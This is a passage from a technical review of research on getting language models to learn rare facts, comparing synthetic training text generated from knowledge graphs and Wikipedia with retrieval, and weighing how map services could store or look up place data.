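Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, turned 45 million triples from the English part of Wikidata into 18 million sentences. Their system, TEKGEN, takes up to five triples about one subject, choosing relations that often occur together in real text, and writes them as a sentence or two. For example, it turned triples on the type, countries and highest point of the Caucasus into "The Caucasus Mountains are a mountain range found in Georgia, Armenia and Russia" and a second sentence on Mount Elbrus.

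To teach a model to write such sentences, the researchers first paired triples with text. A program searched the opening section of each subject's Wikipedia article and matched a triple to a sentence if the sentence contained any of the object's names. This paired 16 million triples with 8 million sentences, and the researchers fine-tuned Google's T5 model on the pairs.

The model then invented facts. Wikipedia openings usually give a person's dates and occupation together, so the model made up an occupation when the triples lacked one. Given only the birth and death dates of Neff Maiava, a wrestler from American Samoa, it called him "an Albanian actor". A short second round of fine-tuning, on a small dataset whose sentences state exactly what the triples contain, reduced the problem. A scoring model also discarded the worst 1% of the output. A model that writes sentences from shop records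 could similarly add plausible opening hours to a record that has none.

Agarwal and colleagues added these sentences to the documents that REALM, a model with a built-in search step, consults when it answers. Despite the paper's title, they didn't train a model to store the sentences in its weights. On fill-in-the-blank questions about people's births and deaths, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 80.3%, mostly because accuracy on dates of birth rose from 49.1% to 76.8%. Adding the raw triples instead raised overall accuracy to 76.3%. When REALM searched only the graph, without Wikipedia, the raw triples and the sentences did about equally well (63.0% and 62.8%). The researchers suspect that the sentences did better alongside Wikipedia because they resemble the other text REALM searches.

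The experiment therefore shows that a graph contains facts that are missing from Wikipedia's prose or hard to find there, and that a model can use them when it retrieves them. It is harder for a model to store them, because TEKGEN writes each fact only once, always starting from the subject. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies show that a model trained on one fixed wording of a fact often can't answer questions about that fact.

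### Text about pairs of entities

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, aimed at storage. Their source was 265 articles and short books with 1.3 million tokens in total, which is tiny for continued pre-training. The smallest comparable project they list used over 10,000 times as much. Their method, EntiGraph, turns the source into a much larger body of text in two steps:

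1. A language model reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. For a pair or a group of three of these entities, the model receives the document again and writes a passage on how they are related in it.

EntiGraph can produce a great deal of text without repeating itself, because a document with 50 entities has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three to write about. Its graph is only implicit, since it never stores triples. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to write 455 million tokens, about 350 for each token of the source. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on this text twice, mixing in ordinary web text so that the model wouldn't forget what it knew.

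The test had 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents, each with four options. Llama 3 answered 39.5% correctly before the training and 56.2% after it. Each doubling of the generated text added about the same number of percentage points, with no sign of levelling off at 455 million tokens.

Two simpler methods did much worse. Training on the 1.3 million original tokens left the model slightly worse than before, probably because repeating so little text damaged its general English. Repeatedly paraphrasing the documents, which rewords facts but seldom connects them to anything new, improved the model only slowly. The researchers stopped at 38 million tokens, when EntiGraph was already clearly ahead.

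Yang and colleagues explain the scaling curve with a simple model of a graph. The source states some relations outright, and others follow by chaining. A passage about two entities writes down the chain between them, such as the two steps that link Beijing railway station to Beijing. The share of relations that a trained model knows is then roughly

$$\text{accuracy}(t) \approx p + C\Big(1 - \sum_k \mu_k (1 - a_k)^t\Big),$$

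where t is the amount of generated text, p is the share of relations that the source states, C limits how much chaining can add, and μ_k is the share of the remaining relations that each new passage supplies with probability a_k. A relation with a probability of 0.01 per passage has a 63% chance of having come up after 100 passages. One with a probability of 0.0001 has a 1% chance. The easy relations fill in first and the others need ever more text, which produces the long logarithmic stretch. Eventually the curve should flatten, because generated text can't supply facts that don't follow from the source.

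The closed-book gain is real, though the comparison with retrieval makes it look larger than it is. The original Llama 3 scored 60.4% when a search step gave it passages from the documents, and Yang and colleagues point out that their training alone achieved 80% of the improvement from retrieval. But the search found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, and Llama 3 still got 40% of them wrong, while GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the whole article in front of it. The 8-billion-parameter model evidently handled these long texts poorly, so its score with retrieval was a low bar. GPT-4 also scored 51.3% without the documents, so it may already have held some of their content and added outside knowledge to the training passages it wrote.

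Yang's later dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), extends the scaling tests to passages written by a small open model and to a set of exam questions from Coursera. Neither the original documents nor these exams resemble a database. A table with one row per shop lacks the repetition of a book, which mentions its main characters hundreds of times.

### One fact at a time

Text that a model writes from a whole article tends to omit minor facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, examined 200 of these omitted facts. The generated text often left out people and places that an article mentions only in passing. It also skipped individual rows of tables and lists, and gave a year where the article had a full date.

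The Tencent researchers therefore had a model list the facts before writing anything. The model reads each article with separate instructions for tables, lists, numbers and prose, and records each fact together with the passage that supports it. A second prompt checks the fact against the passage. The model then writes a training sample that must contain the fact. The sample can be a summary, a rewrite, a continuation of a passage, or a question whose answer is the fact.

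The model extracted 312.7 million facts from 6.7 million English Wikipedia articles. Tables, information boxes and lists, which BERT's developers removed from their training text, supplied 45% of them. In a hand check of 500 articles, 94.1% of the extracted facts were correct, and the model had found 87.6% of the facts present. It had found 82.4% of those in lists and tables, compared with 48.7% when given a single general instruction.

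Some of the instructions address known weaknesses in recall. For a table row, the model varies which column is the answer, so a row about an award produces one question about the winner and another about the year. This gives the facts in both directions, which Berglund and colleagues found necessary. The instructions exclude purely numerical columns because a question that starts from a number sounds unnatural. For a full date, the model also records the year alone.

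Wang and colleagues then continued the pre-training of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens of this text. For comparison, they trained copies on 20 billion tokens that other methods produced from the same articles. They tested the models on two sets of questions. PopQA has about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata triples, with subjects that range from famous to obscure. SimpleQA has short factual questions, each with one verifiable answer.

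| Training text | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.06% | 3.63% |
| Wikipedia articles as they are | 25.23% | 3.90% |
| EntiGraph, adapted | 23.53% | 3.91% |
| Text written from entity triples | 25.10% | 3.85% |
| Text written from paragraphs | 26.35% | 4.52% |
| Text written from longer chunks | 27.43% | 4.21% |
| Text written from free-form facts | 29.80% | 5.63% |

Training on Wikipedia again accounted for 2.2 of the 6.7 points gained on PopQA, so listing and rewriting the facts contributed about two thirds of the gain. A model with 32 billion parameters improved similarly, from 29.17% to 37.22% on PopQA and from 5.94% to 9.11% on SimpleQA.

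EntiGraph's poor result is consistent with the earlier one. Yang and colleagues generated about 1.7 million tokens per document in the earlier experiment, while 20 billion tokens spread over all of Wikipedia come to about 3,000 per article. With so little text, passages about random pairs of entities probably missed most of the facts that PopQA tests.

### Why did triples do worse than free-form facts?

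The triple version, which is the closest to a knowledge graph, did no better than unaltered Wikipedia. Its extractor could record only facts with a subject, a relation and a value in standard form, and the writer then received each triple with its source passage. This result looks discouraging for training models on graphs.

However, the likely cause is that the extractor lost information when it converted articles into triples. Wang and colleagues had another model check how many of an article's facts appeared in the generated text. For articles with 20 to 99 facts, the text written from triples contained 65% of them, and the text written from free-form facts contained 89%. For facts from lists and tables, the figures were 54% and 82%. A plain triple also can't record a reason or a condition, such as that the athlete Ng Sui trained in mainland China because the equipment in Hong Kong wasn't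 good enough.

Across the four versions that differ only in the unit the writer starts from, the PopQA score rises with this coverage, which is 65% for triples, 73% for paragraphs, 79% for chunks and 89% for free-form facts. Coverage doesn't fully explain the scores, because WRAP and Nemotron-CC, two established ways of rewriting passages, covered 83% and 85% of the facts in such articles but scored only 25.74% and 26.42%.

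The result is a good reason not to convert articles into triples before writing training text from them. It is much weaker evidence against writing text from a graph that didn't come from prose, which Wang and colleagues didn't test. A map database, for example, already stores its facts in columns, so a program can read them without losing any.

### Which questions improved?

Almost all the gains were on questions about little-known subjects. Wang and colleagues grouped the PopQA questions by the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores.

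| Page views a month | Questions | Original model | Rewritten passages (WRAP) | Free-form facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 1,399 | 25.1% | 32.5% | 38.2% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5,791 | 11.6% | 14.7% | 20.6% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 4,259 | 19.6% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| Over 10,000 | 2,807 | 50.6% | 48.7% | 49.9% |

The 0.7-point drop for the most viewed subjects is about 20 questions out of 2,807 and could easily be chance. The model had presumably learned most of what it could about these subjects from ordinary text. The larger model showed the same pattern, rising from 28.6% to 40.3% for the least viewed subjects and from 56.7% to 58.1% for the most viewed. This split by popularity, which DKPLM and KEHRL lacked, is good evidence that generated text supplies rare facts.

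The original model scored 25.1% on the lowest group but only 11.6% on the next group up, although the lowest group's subjects are more obscure. Many of the questions in the lowest group must be easier to guess, perhaps because the subject's name suggests the answer, so some of the 13-point gain may be better guessing.

The model still couldn't answer most questions about rare facts after training. Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 questions from a cleaned version of SimpleQA and found the answer in the corresponding Wikipedia article for 555 of them. After training, the model answered 6.2% of all the questions correctly. Given 64 attempts at each question, it answered 37.5% of them correctly at least once, up from 29.6% before training. Some of the facts may therefore be in the weights but hard to recall, though repeated guessing would account for part of both figures.

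Too little text per fact probably explains the low scores. The researchers generated 142 million samples from 312.7 million facts, so fewer than half of the facts can have had a sample of their own, though a summary often covers several. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach full capacity. In Wang and colleagues' comparisons, which used only questions and answers, limiting each fact to one question lowered the PopQA score from 27.0% to 25.7%. Leaving out half of the facts lowered it to 24.8%, even though the remaining facts got twice as much text. For a fixed amount of text, covering more facts apparently helped more than repeating fewer of them.

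### What happened to other abilities?

Wang and colleagues also tested their text as a small part of ordinary training. They trained OLMo 3 on a general mixture of 100 billion tokens, then repeated the run with 5 billion of those tokens replaced by text written from facts. The PopQA score rose from 23.2% to 26.1%, and the average over 12 general tests rose from 68.2 to 69.3.

Five of the 12 scores fell.

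| Test | General mixture | With 5% text written from facts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.20 | 82.40 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 66.51 | 65.93 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.53 | 79.08 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 65.11 | 64.72 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 74.20 | 73.87 |

Four of the losses are under 0.6 points and may be noise. The loss on OpenBookQA is larger, but it comes to about 14 questions if the test has its usual 500. Two tests, HellaSwag and SQuAD v2, account for about four fifths of the average gain. A safer conclusion is that giving 5% of the mixture to facts did little harm.

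The experiment is also limited because all its text came from English Wikipedia, where even the least viewed subject in PopQA has a page. Grading errors aren't a major concern, because a team member reviewed the automatic grader and agreed with it 98.6% of the time.

### More text for fewer facts

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher scores. In this method, developed at Meta, the model takes a document and generates its own ways of studying it, such as paraphrasing it, testing itself on it, linking it to other knowledge or drawing analogies. The researchers then train on the resulting text.

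An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 66% of the SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same documents gave about 16%, judging by the reported improvement of 313%. On FinanceBench, a test about company filings, the model scored 26%, compared with about 10% for ordinary fine-tuning.

The model got these scores after training on the benchmark's own source documents, which are a tiny part of Wikipedia. This concentration explains most of the difference from the 6.2% that Wang and colleagues measured, though the two sets of questions also differ. A small model can evidently learn obscure facts if it is trained on enough varied text about them.

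Lin and colleagues then applied the method to all of Wikipedia. They generated a trillion tokens, 50 times as many as Wang and colleagues used, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model, WikiExpert, on them. It outperformed models with hundreds of billions of parameters on factual questions. Li's finding that newer models of the same size know no more facts therefore reflects the general data mixtures on which developers usually train, rather than a limit on what a model of that size can store.

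Generated text can also pass on the errors of the model that wrote it, since Active Reading has no step for checking facts. When Wang and colleagues removed such a step from their own method, scores fell only from 29.80% to 29.77% on PopQA and from 5.63% to 5.49% on SimpleQA. Their extractor was already right 94% of the time, so checking might help a less careful method more.

### Training on nothing but generated text

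*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several European universities, describes models trained from scratch on SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Most of the articles are on Wikipedia's list of vital topics. For each section of an article, the researchers generated about 100 questions that varied in type, difficulty, style, language and intended reader. Another model then used that section and a related one to write a line of reasoning and an answer. For a fifth of the questions, the right response was to refuse, correct the question or express doubt.

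To check that the text made the difference, the researchers trained the same 600-million-parameter design on English Wikipedia, repeated about 17 times, and gave it some practice in answering questions. This model averaged 10.2% on eight tests with open answers. The SYNTH model, trained on the same amount of varied text about a small selection of Wikipedia articles, averaged 24.3%. Some of the gap may come from practice, since SYNTH consists of questions and answers and the Wikipedia model saw far fewer of them.

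A SYNTH model's knowledge drops fairly sharply outside its source articles. The researchers asked their largest model, which uses about a billion parameters at a time, about 500 subjects from the source articles and 600 from other good Wikipedia articles of similar popularity. It declined to answer for 20% of the first group and 67% of the second. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable statements were right for the first group and 62% for the second. On the second group, a model of similar size trained on web text declined 7% of the time and was right 81% of the time.

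The SYNTH models show the same limit in geography. They do about as well as rivals of their size on many multiple-choice tests but lag substantially on GeoBench, a geography benchmark. The researchers attribute this to the small set of source articles. A selection of 58,698 vital topics contains few towns, and general skill in answering questions couldn't make up for the missing ones.

The method can also teach a model a specialised field after its initial training. The researchers generated about 460 million tokens from telecommunications standards and Wikipedia articles, and continued training the 600-million-parameter model on them. Its score on a test of telecommunications questions rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. Technical standards are closer to a company's own records than encyclopedia articles are, but they are still prose rather than a graph or database.

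### Training against the popular wrong answer

More text about a rare fact may not be enough if the model strongly prefers a popular wrong answer, as in the experiments where models answered Dubai when the event was in Istanbul. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, train against this preference directly. They first collect the answers that the model tends to give to each type of question, then pair the right answer to each question with five of the wrong ones. In one of their examples, the question is what Arno was the capital of, or rather what its capital was: Florence is right and Rome is wrong. (Arno was a department of Napoleon's empire.)

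The training loss has two parts. The first is direct preference optimisation, a method that rewards a model for favouring one answer over another. In simplified form,

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}})\big) + \lambda L_{\text{words}},$$

where each r is the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become since training began, σ is the logistic function, β is 0.1, and λ sets the weight of the ordinary word-prediction loss. Before any training, both r values are 0 and the first term is 0.69. If the right answer becomes ten times as probable and the wrong one a tenth as probable, the difference is 4.6 and the term falls to 0.49.

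The term would fall by just as much if the wrong answer became a hundred times less probable and the right one stayed as probable as before. Used alone, it can therefore suppress wrong answers without teaching the right ones. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 13.1% on PopQA before training and 9.7% after training with this term alone. Word prediction alone raised the score to 30.0%, and the two together raised it to 37.7%. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the combination raised the score from 19.4% to 63.4%.

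These numbers aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' 29.80%. Liu and colleagues trained on the PopQA questions and answers themselves, repeated three times, and don't mention holding any back for the test. They measured how well a model memorises about 13,000 facts, and the 4-billion-parameter model still got most of them wrong. The experiment does show that lowering the probability of popular wrong answers makes memorisation more efficient, since the comparison with word prediction used the same questions.

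Liu and colleagues also believe that the models already held many of the facts. Asked what Yungay is the capital of, the model ranked the right answer, Yungay Province, 29th among its candidates. But it gave that answer a probability of about 6 × 10<sup>−33</sup>, and the answer mostly repeats the name in the question, so the model could have produced it without knowing anything about Peru.

Scores on some general tests fell, although the researchers report no noticeable decline. The score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8 to 66.1, and the score on school mathematics from 83.6 to 81.0. The score on harder mathematics rose from 14.5 to 17.2. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts was far worse and cut the school mathematics score to 0.5.

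### What would a table of places need?

None of these experiments trained a model on a table of places. PretrainRL comes closest, because one of its datasets has 4,000 questions, about a quarter of the total, on the locations of things in Wikidata. The smallest model's score on the whole dataset rose from 20.7% to 46.2%, but Liu and colleagues don't report a separate score for locations. None of the experiments tested coordinates, and PopQA has no questions with numerical answers.

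Facts in a table are already separate, unlike those in an article, so a program can write sentences from them without first extracting them, and can check each sentence against its row. This avoids losing facts that appear in lists or replacing exact values with vaguer ones.

The amount of text is manageable too. Writing 100 differently worded sentences for each of Baidu's POIs, about as many variations as SYNTH has for each section, would produce about 120 billion tokens. Generating SYNTH's 80 billion tokens took about 6,100 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. At that rate, the map text would take roughly 9,200 processor-hours, or about four days on 100 processors.

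Finding 100 useful things to write about a pharmacy is harder. Wikipedia sentences have other facts around them, which give a model several ways to reach an answer, while a table row holds little more than a name, an address and a type. The results for EntiGraph suggest adding relations between places. A program could compute from coordinates that the pharmacy is 120 metres north of the station, and every such sentence would be correct. Forty million places form 800 trillion pairs, so the program would have to keep to near neighbours. One sentence for each of the 363 million shared-cell links in Baidu's graph would take only about 11 billion tokens. ERNIE-GeoL's random walks already put neighbouring places in the same document, but without stating how they are related.

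This approach helps less with coordinates. Relations to neighbours help a model locate a shop only if it already knows where some of the neighbours are, and rewording a sentence leaves the digits in it unchanged. ReaGeo's results for Beijing are still the best evidence that a language model can store coordinates.

SYNTH includes questions that have no good answer, and it might be worth doing the same for shops that are missing from the table. A model trained to decline questions about unfamiliar subjects is less likely to invent an address for a café that wasn't in its training data, though it will also sometimes decline questions it could have answered correctly.

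## When is it better to look a fact up than to train it in?

A map service can also look up a café's address when someone asks for it and give it to the model, instead of training it in. This usually works far better than training, provided the search finds the right record. GPT-6 Luna answered nearly every question about West Lafayette correctly once it could query a map database, and GPT-4.1 judged directions between cities better with their coordinates in the prompt. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the facts in Wikipedia raised its PopQA score by less than seven points. But a search can fail on the rare and misspelt names that people type into maps, and trained-in knowledge can help in those cases.

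### When a search helps and when it misleads

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA to find out which questions need a search. Its questions cover 16 kinds of relation, each with a fixed template such as "In what city was ... born?" The models they tested are obsolete, but the pattern in their results probably still holds.

GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly without help, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views. A model with 6 billion parameters got 15% of those right, so size helped little. When the researchers added the top paragraph from a Wikipedia search to the prompt, a model with 2.7 billion parameters did better on the least popular subjects than GPT-3 did without one.

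| GPT-3's answer | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the paragraph | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with it | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without it | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

Search corrected GPT-3's answers to 17% of the questions and made its answers to another 10% wrong, mostly on popular subjects. These figures imply that GPT-3 was right about 84% of the time when the retrieved paragraph contained the answer. When it didn't, GPT-3 was right about 10% of the time, compared with 22% on the same questions with no paragraph. The new errors therefore came mainly from bad search results, which GPT-3 relied on instead of its own knowledge.

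Mallen and colleagues then searched only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each relation. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above any method without a threshold, and skipping searches also cut the cost of running GPT-3. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa, Iso and colleagues, 2024) also considers how common the relation is, because models recall popular relations of little-known entities fairly well. For map data, either rule would mean looking up the answer to nearly every question about a shop in the database.

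### Searching for a rare name

Many search systems use a text encoder and return the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector. The encoder learned from ordinary text, so it too has trouble with rare names. An older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on PopQA.

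| Search method | Answer in top ten passages, rare subjects | Answer in top ten passages, frequent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| Contriever (encoder) | 52.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed (newer, larger encoder) | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| Contriever retrained on random rare examples | 66.8% | 82.7% |
| Contriever retrained on selected rare examples (RPDR) | 74.5% | 81.3% |

The newer encoder is much better than BM25 on frequent subjects but still worse on rare ones. For a question about where Pope John XIX was born, Contriever ranked an article on John X of Antioch first. John X was born in Syria, while the pope was born in Rome. It had mostly matched the common word "John".

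To fix this, the researchers retrained Contriever on questions about rare subjects, which they generated from Wikidata, leaving out the triples in PopQA. They kept only examples whose vectors another model could turn back into the original text, a sign that the vector still contained the name. Training on rare examples accounted for about two thirds of the 22-point gain, and this selection accounted for the rest. The retrained encoder still failed on names with unusual spellings, such as the Hungarian footballer Ernő Noskó. Adding a small classifier that sends some questions to BM25 instead of the encoder raised the figure from 74.5% to 79.1%.

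Finding a passage doesn't guarantee a right answer. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 22.7% of the questions about rare subjects from memory, 29.7% with passages found by Contriever and 41.4% with passages found by RPDR. The last figure is well below 74.5%, partly because a passage can contain the right word without stating the fact.

Misspellings cause a different problem. When a user types "Yichi", BM25 adds nothing to a record's score for containing "Yizi", however rare and informative that name is.

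### A record in twenty tokens

A database returns the fields of a particular record, without irrelevant paragraphs. A geocoding service also matches the address to a record and returns only the coordinates. The model then copies the digits from its prompt, which is much easier than recalling them. But a well-connected entity in a knowledge graph can have hundreds of triples, and including them all makes the prompt long and slow to process.

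*KoRe* (Cavicchini, Giunchiglia and Staiano, 2026) compresses the triples instead. Its system fetches an entity's direct neighbours from Wikidata and turns each name and relation into a vector. A graph neural network then combines the vectors of linked entities into one summary. The system approximates this summary with 20 codes from a fixed list of 128, and puts the vectors for those codes into the prompt as if they were tokens. The language model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, needs only light fine-tuning.

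For comparison, the original Qwen3 received the triples as text. An answer counted as first if the model ranked every token in it first, and as top ten if the model ranked every token in the top ten.

| Test | Form of the facts | Right answer first | Right answer in top ten | Prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-REx | Text | 33.9% | 75.9% | 252 |
| Tri-REx | KoRe | 28.1% | 63.5% | 70 |
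| SimpleQuestions | Text | 6.2% | 82.5% | 248 |
| SimpleQuestions | KoRe, fine-tuned on this test's training questions | 51.5% | 77.8% | 64 |
| WebQSP | Text | 1.8% | 41.7% | 677 |
| WebQSP | KoRe, fine-tuned on SimpleQuestions | 51.4% | 86.0% | 63 |

KoRe's large lead in first-place answers is probably misleading. Cavicchini and colleagues suspect that the model that reads text began its answers with a conversational phrase, which lowers its score. A fair comparison would need a second copy of Qwen3 fine-tuned to answer from text. KoRe works for entities it was not trained on because its encoder reads their names, so it should also work for a new shop.

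The compression is a bigger problem for maps. Each code is one of 128 and so holds 7 bits, which limits 20 codes to 140 bits. Picking one entity out of a million takes 20 bits, so the 20 codes can specify at most seven arbitrary facts of that kind. An entity in SimpleQuestions could come with up to 10,000 edges. KoRe must therefore lose most details and rely on Qwen3 to fill some of them in. That may be good enough for "which country is this river in?", but not for a house number. The tests also supplied the right central entity, so they don't show how KoRe would handle a misspelt name.

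### Parameters fetched when needed

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple, 2026) describes a language model that keeps facts in trained parameters but loads only a small share of those parameters for each question. The researchers divided 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by subject, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and so on for four levels. Each group has its own parameters. When a question arrives, a program finds the closest group at each level and adds those groups' parameters to the feed-forward layers of a small language model. For example, a model with 160 million parameters adds 18 million from a bank of 4.6 billion.

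In an ordinary model, every document can change all the weights, so later text tends to overwrite a fact that appeared only a few times. A block changes only when training reaches a document from its own group. A single block of the same size, trained and used for every question, served as a control to check that the gain didn't come just from extra parameters and training.

| Parameters in the small model | Model alone | With one general block | With fetched blocks |
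|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 34.1% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410 million | 40.9% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

These are average scores on tests that need specific knowledge. The gain was much larger on the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. For the fifth of the elements that appear least often in the training text, the largest model's accuracy rose from 17% to 83%, or from about 4 to 20 of the 24 elements. Even these elements are probably far better documented than a neighbourhood pharmacy.

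The method also beat a simple text search in a separate comparison, though the models had not been trained to use passages. The largest model scored 46.9% alone, 49.2% with passages from Wikipedia and 52.4% with fetched blocks. The middle model scored 45.7% with both blocks and passages, 44.5% with blocks alone and 41.6% with passages alone. On a server, fetching added less than 10% to the time for a 40-token answer.

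Other designs separate rare facts from the main model. According to Pouransari and colleagues, *Memory layers at scale* (2024) adds large lookup tables of trained values to some feed-forward layers, which improves scores on factual tests. FlexOlmo (2025) joins a publicly trained model to interchangeable parts trained on private data. A map company could train such a part on its own records without giving them to the developer of the main model. Another 2025 project excludes retrieved facts from the training loss, so that the model learns to look them up instead of memorising them.

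Fetched blocks of parameters suit maps in principle because people usually ask about one area at a time. A phone could load the block for Suzhou when its owner arrives there. The largest bank has 21 billion parameters, more than the 13 billion that 40 million places might need on the most pessimistic estimate above. Nobody seems to have tried this, and if blocks are grouped by subject, one might hold pharmacies from many cities instead of all the places in Suzhou.

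### When shops move and close

When a place moves, a corrected database entry takes effect at once, but a model keeps the old address until it is retrained. Suppose 10% of places move or close each year and Baidu retrains its model every six months. On average, 2.5% of the locations in the model would then be out of date, or about a million of Baidu's 40 million places.

Training in only the changes would take less computation than retraining on everything, but it can damage other facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a graph of 432,562 facts checked against Wikidata. They replaced selected facts with plausible false ones, such as Lyon as the capital of France, and fine-tuned four open models with 2 to 31 billion parameters on them. For each change they wrote 150 questions and answers stating the new fact,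 and mixed in 500 on other subjects to protect the model's existing knowledge. They then retested facts that the model had previously got right and that were one to five links away from the changed one. Across roughly 139,000 such checks, about 36% of the answers had become wrong.

Facts that share their answer with many other facts were the most likely to go wrong. This is a bad sign for maps, because even the fact that an obscure pharmacy lies in Dongcheng District counts as popular by this measure, since thousands of other places also lie there.

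The 36% probably overstates the damage from a careful update. In another test, the researchers made 100 changes at once and asked about entities unrelated to any of them. Qwen3.5, with 9 billion parameters, got wrong about 90% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. This suggests that the fine-tuning was too strong, rather than that errors spread from fact to fact. Making Lyon the capital also contradicts much more of what a model has learned than updating a shop's address, which conflicts with little except the old address.

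The proposed remedy, PopAnchor, penalises the model during training if its answers to a small set of popular questions change. In the graph test on the same Qwen model, this lowered the share of spoiled answers from 79.8% to 68.0%. Protecting randomly chosen facts instead lowered it to 74.7%.

Storing facts in separate memory blocks might limit such damage. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked access to the best-matching sixteenth of a memory bank, accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%, so the facts are at least partly confined to particular blocks. They suggest editing or replacing blocks to change facts, but did not test whether this leaves other facts intact.

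### Do models know when to look something up?

Many systems let the model decide when to search, which works only if the model recognises that it doesn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test run by the AI comparison firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess when they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. The October 2026 version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy.

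Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% at its highest effort setting. The lowest rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

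Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, as it appears to be, the model got 12% of the questions wrong and did not fully answer another 9%. Even the most accurate model would then have a guess rate of about 57%, meaning it gave wrong answers to that share of the questions it didn't get right.

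A model can have a low rate without much knowledge. The tiny LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, presumably because it declines most questions. The rate can also change quickly between models from the same company. On the earlier version of the test, it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

The questions don't cover shop addresses, about which models have even less information. Given a guess rate above 50%, it is safer for a map service to query the database every time than to let the model decide whether to search.

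### One misspelt query, two routes

A Baidu user typed "No.1 Songzhuang Road Yichi Food" when looking for Yizi Food (Suzhou) Co., and also got the street name slightly wrong. A model trained like ERNIE-GeoL can predict a grid cell from this query. If its training linked similar names or the street to the right part of Suzhou, the cell will be nearby. But even a cell within three kilometres, which counted as a success in ERNIE-GeoL's test, could leave hundreds of companies to choose from in an industrial park. The model would also predict a cell if the company had moved last month or had never existed, and nothing in the output would show the mistake.

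A plain database lookup fails earlier, at finding the right record. No record for the right company contains "Yichi", and a search for "Food" alone returns thousands of companies. A search that allows a few wrong letters finds Yizi Food along with many similar names, and the wrong street name in the query may match a real street in another city. If the right record comes up, it has the exact coordinates and shows whether the company is still open.

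Lookup and training work best together. A model trained on past searches can offer "Yizi" as a possible correction for "Yichi", and can split the query into a street, a house number and a company name. The database then returns perhaps twenty candidates near the user, the model ranks them, and the service shows the coordinates from the top record. Training has to cover how people misspell names and which names go with which areas, both of which change slowly, but the coordinates can stay in the database.

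The best evidence for training in this kind of knowledge is Alibaba's test in Hangzhou, where continued pre-training on map text more than doubled the share of queries for which BERT ranked the right place first. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) also argues for training in knowledge, but for general questions. A model that doesn't know that MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

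Training also helps with ranking. Comparing separate vectors is the only method fast enough for millions of places, and a trained model has to produce those vectors. A good ranking also depends partly on patterns across millions of journeys, such as where people usually go after work, which no single record contains.

Speed and offline use are weaker arguments for storing the addresses themselves in the model. In tests by Mallen and colleagues, reading a retrieved paragraph nearly doubled the response time of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, but a map record is much shorter than a paragraph, so it should add less delay. A phone without a connection can't query Baidu's servers, but it can keep a copy of the database. At roughly 100 bytes for a name, address and position, 40 million places would take up about 4 gigabytes, less than half the size of Apple's smallest memory bank (9 gigabytes).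 A single city would take up far less.
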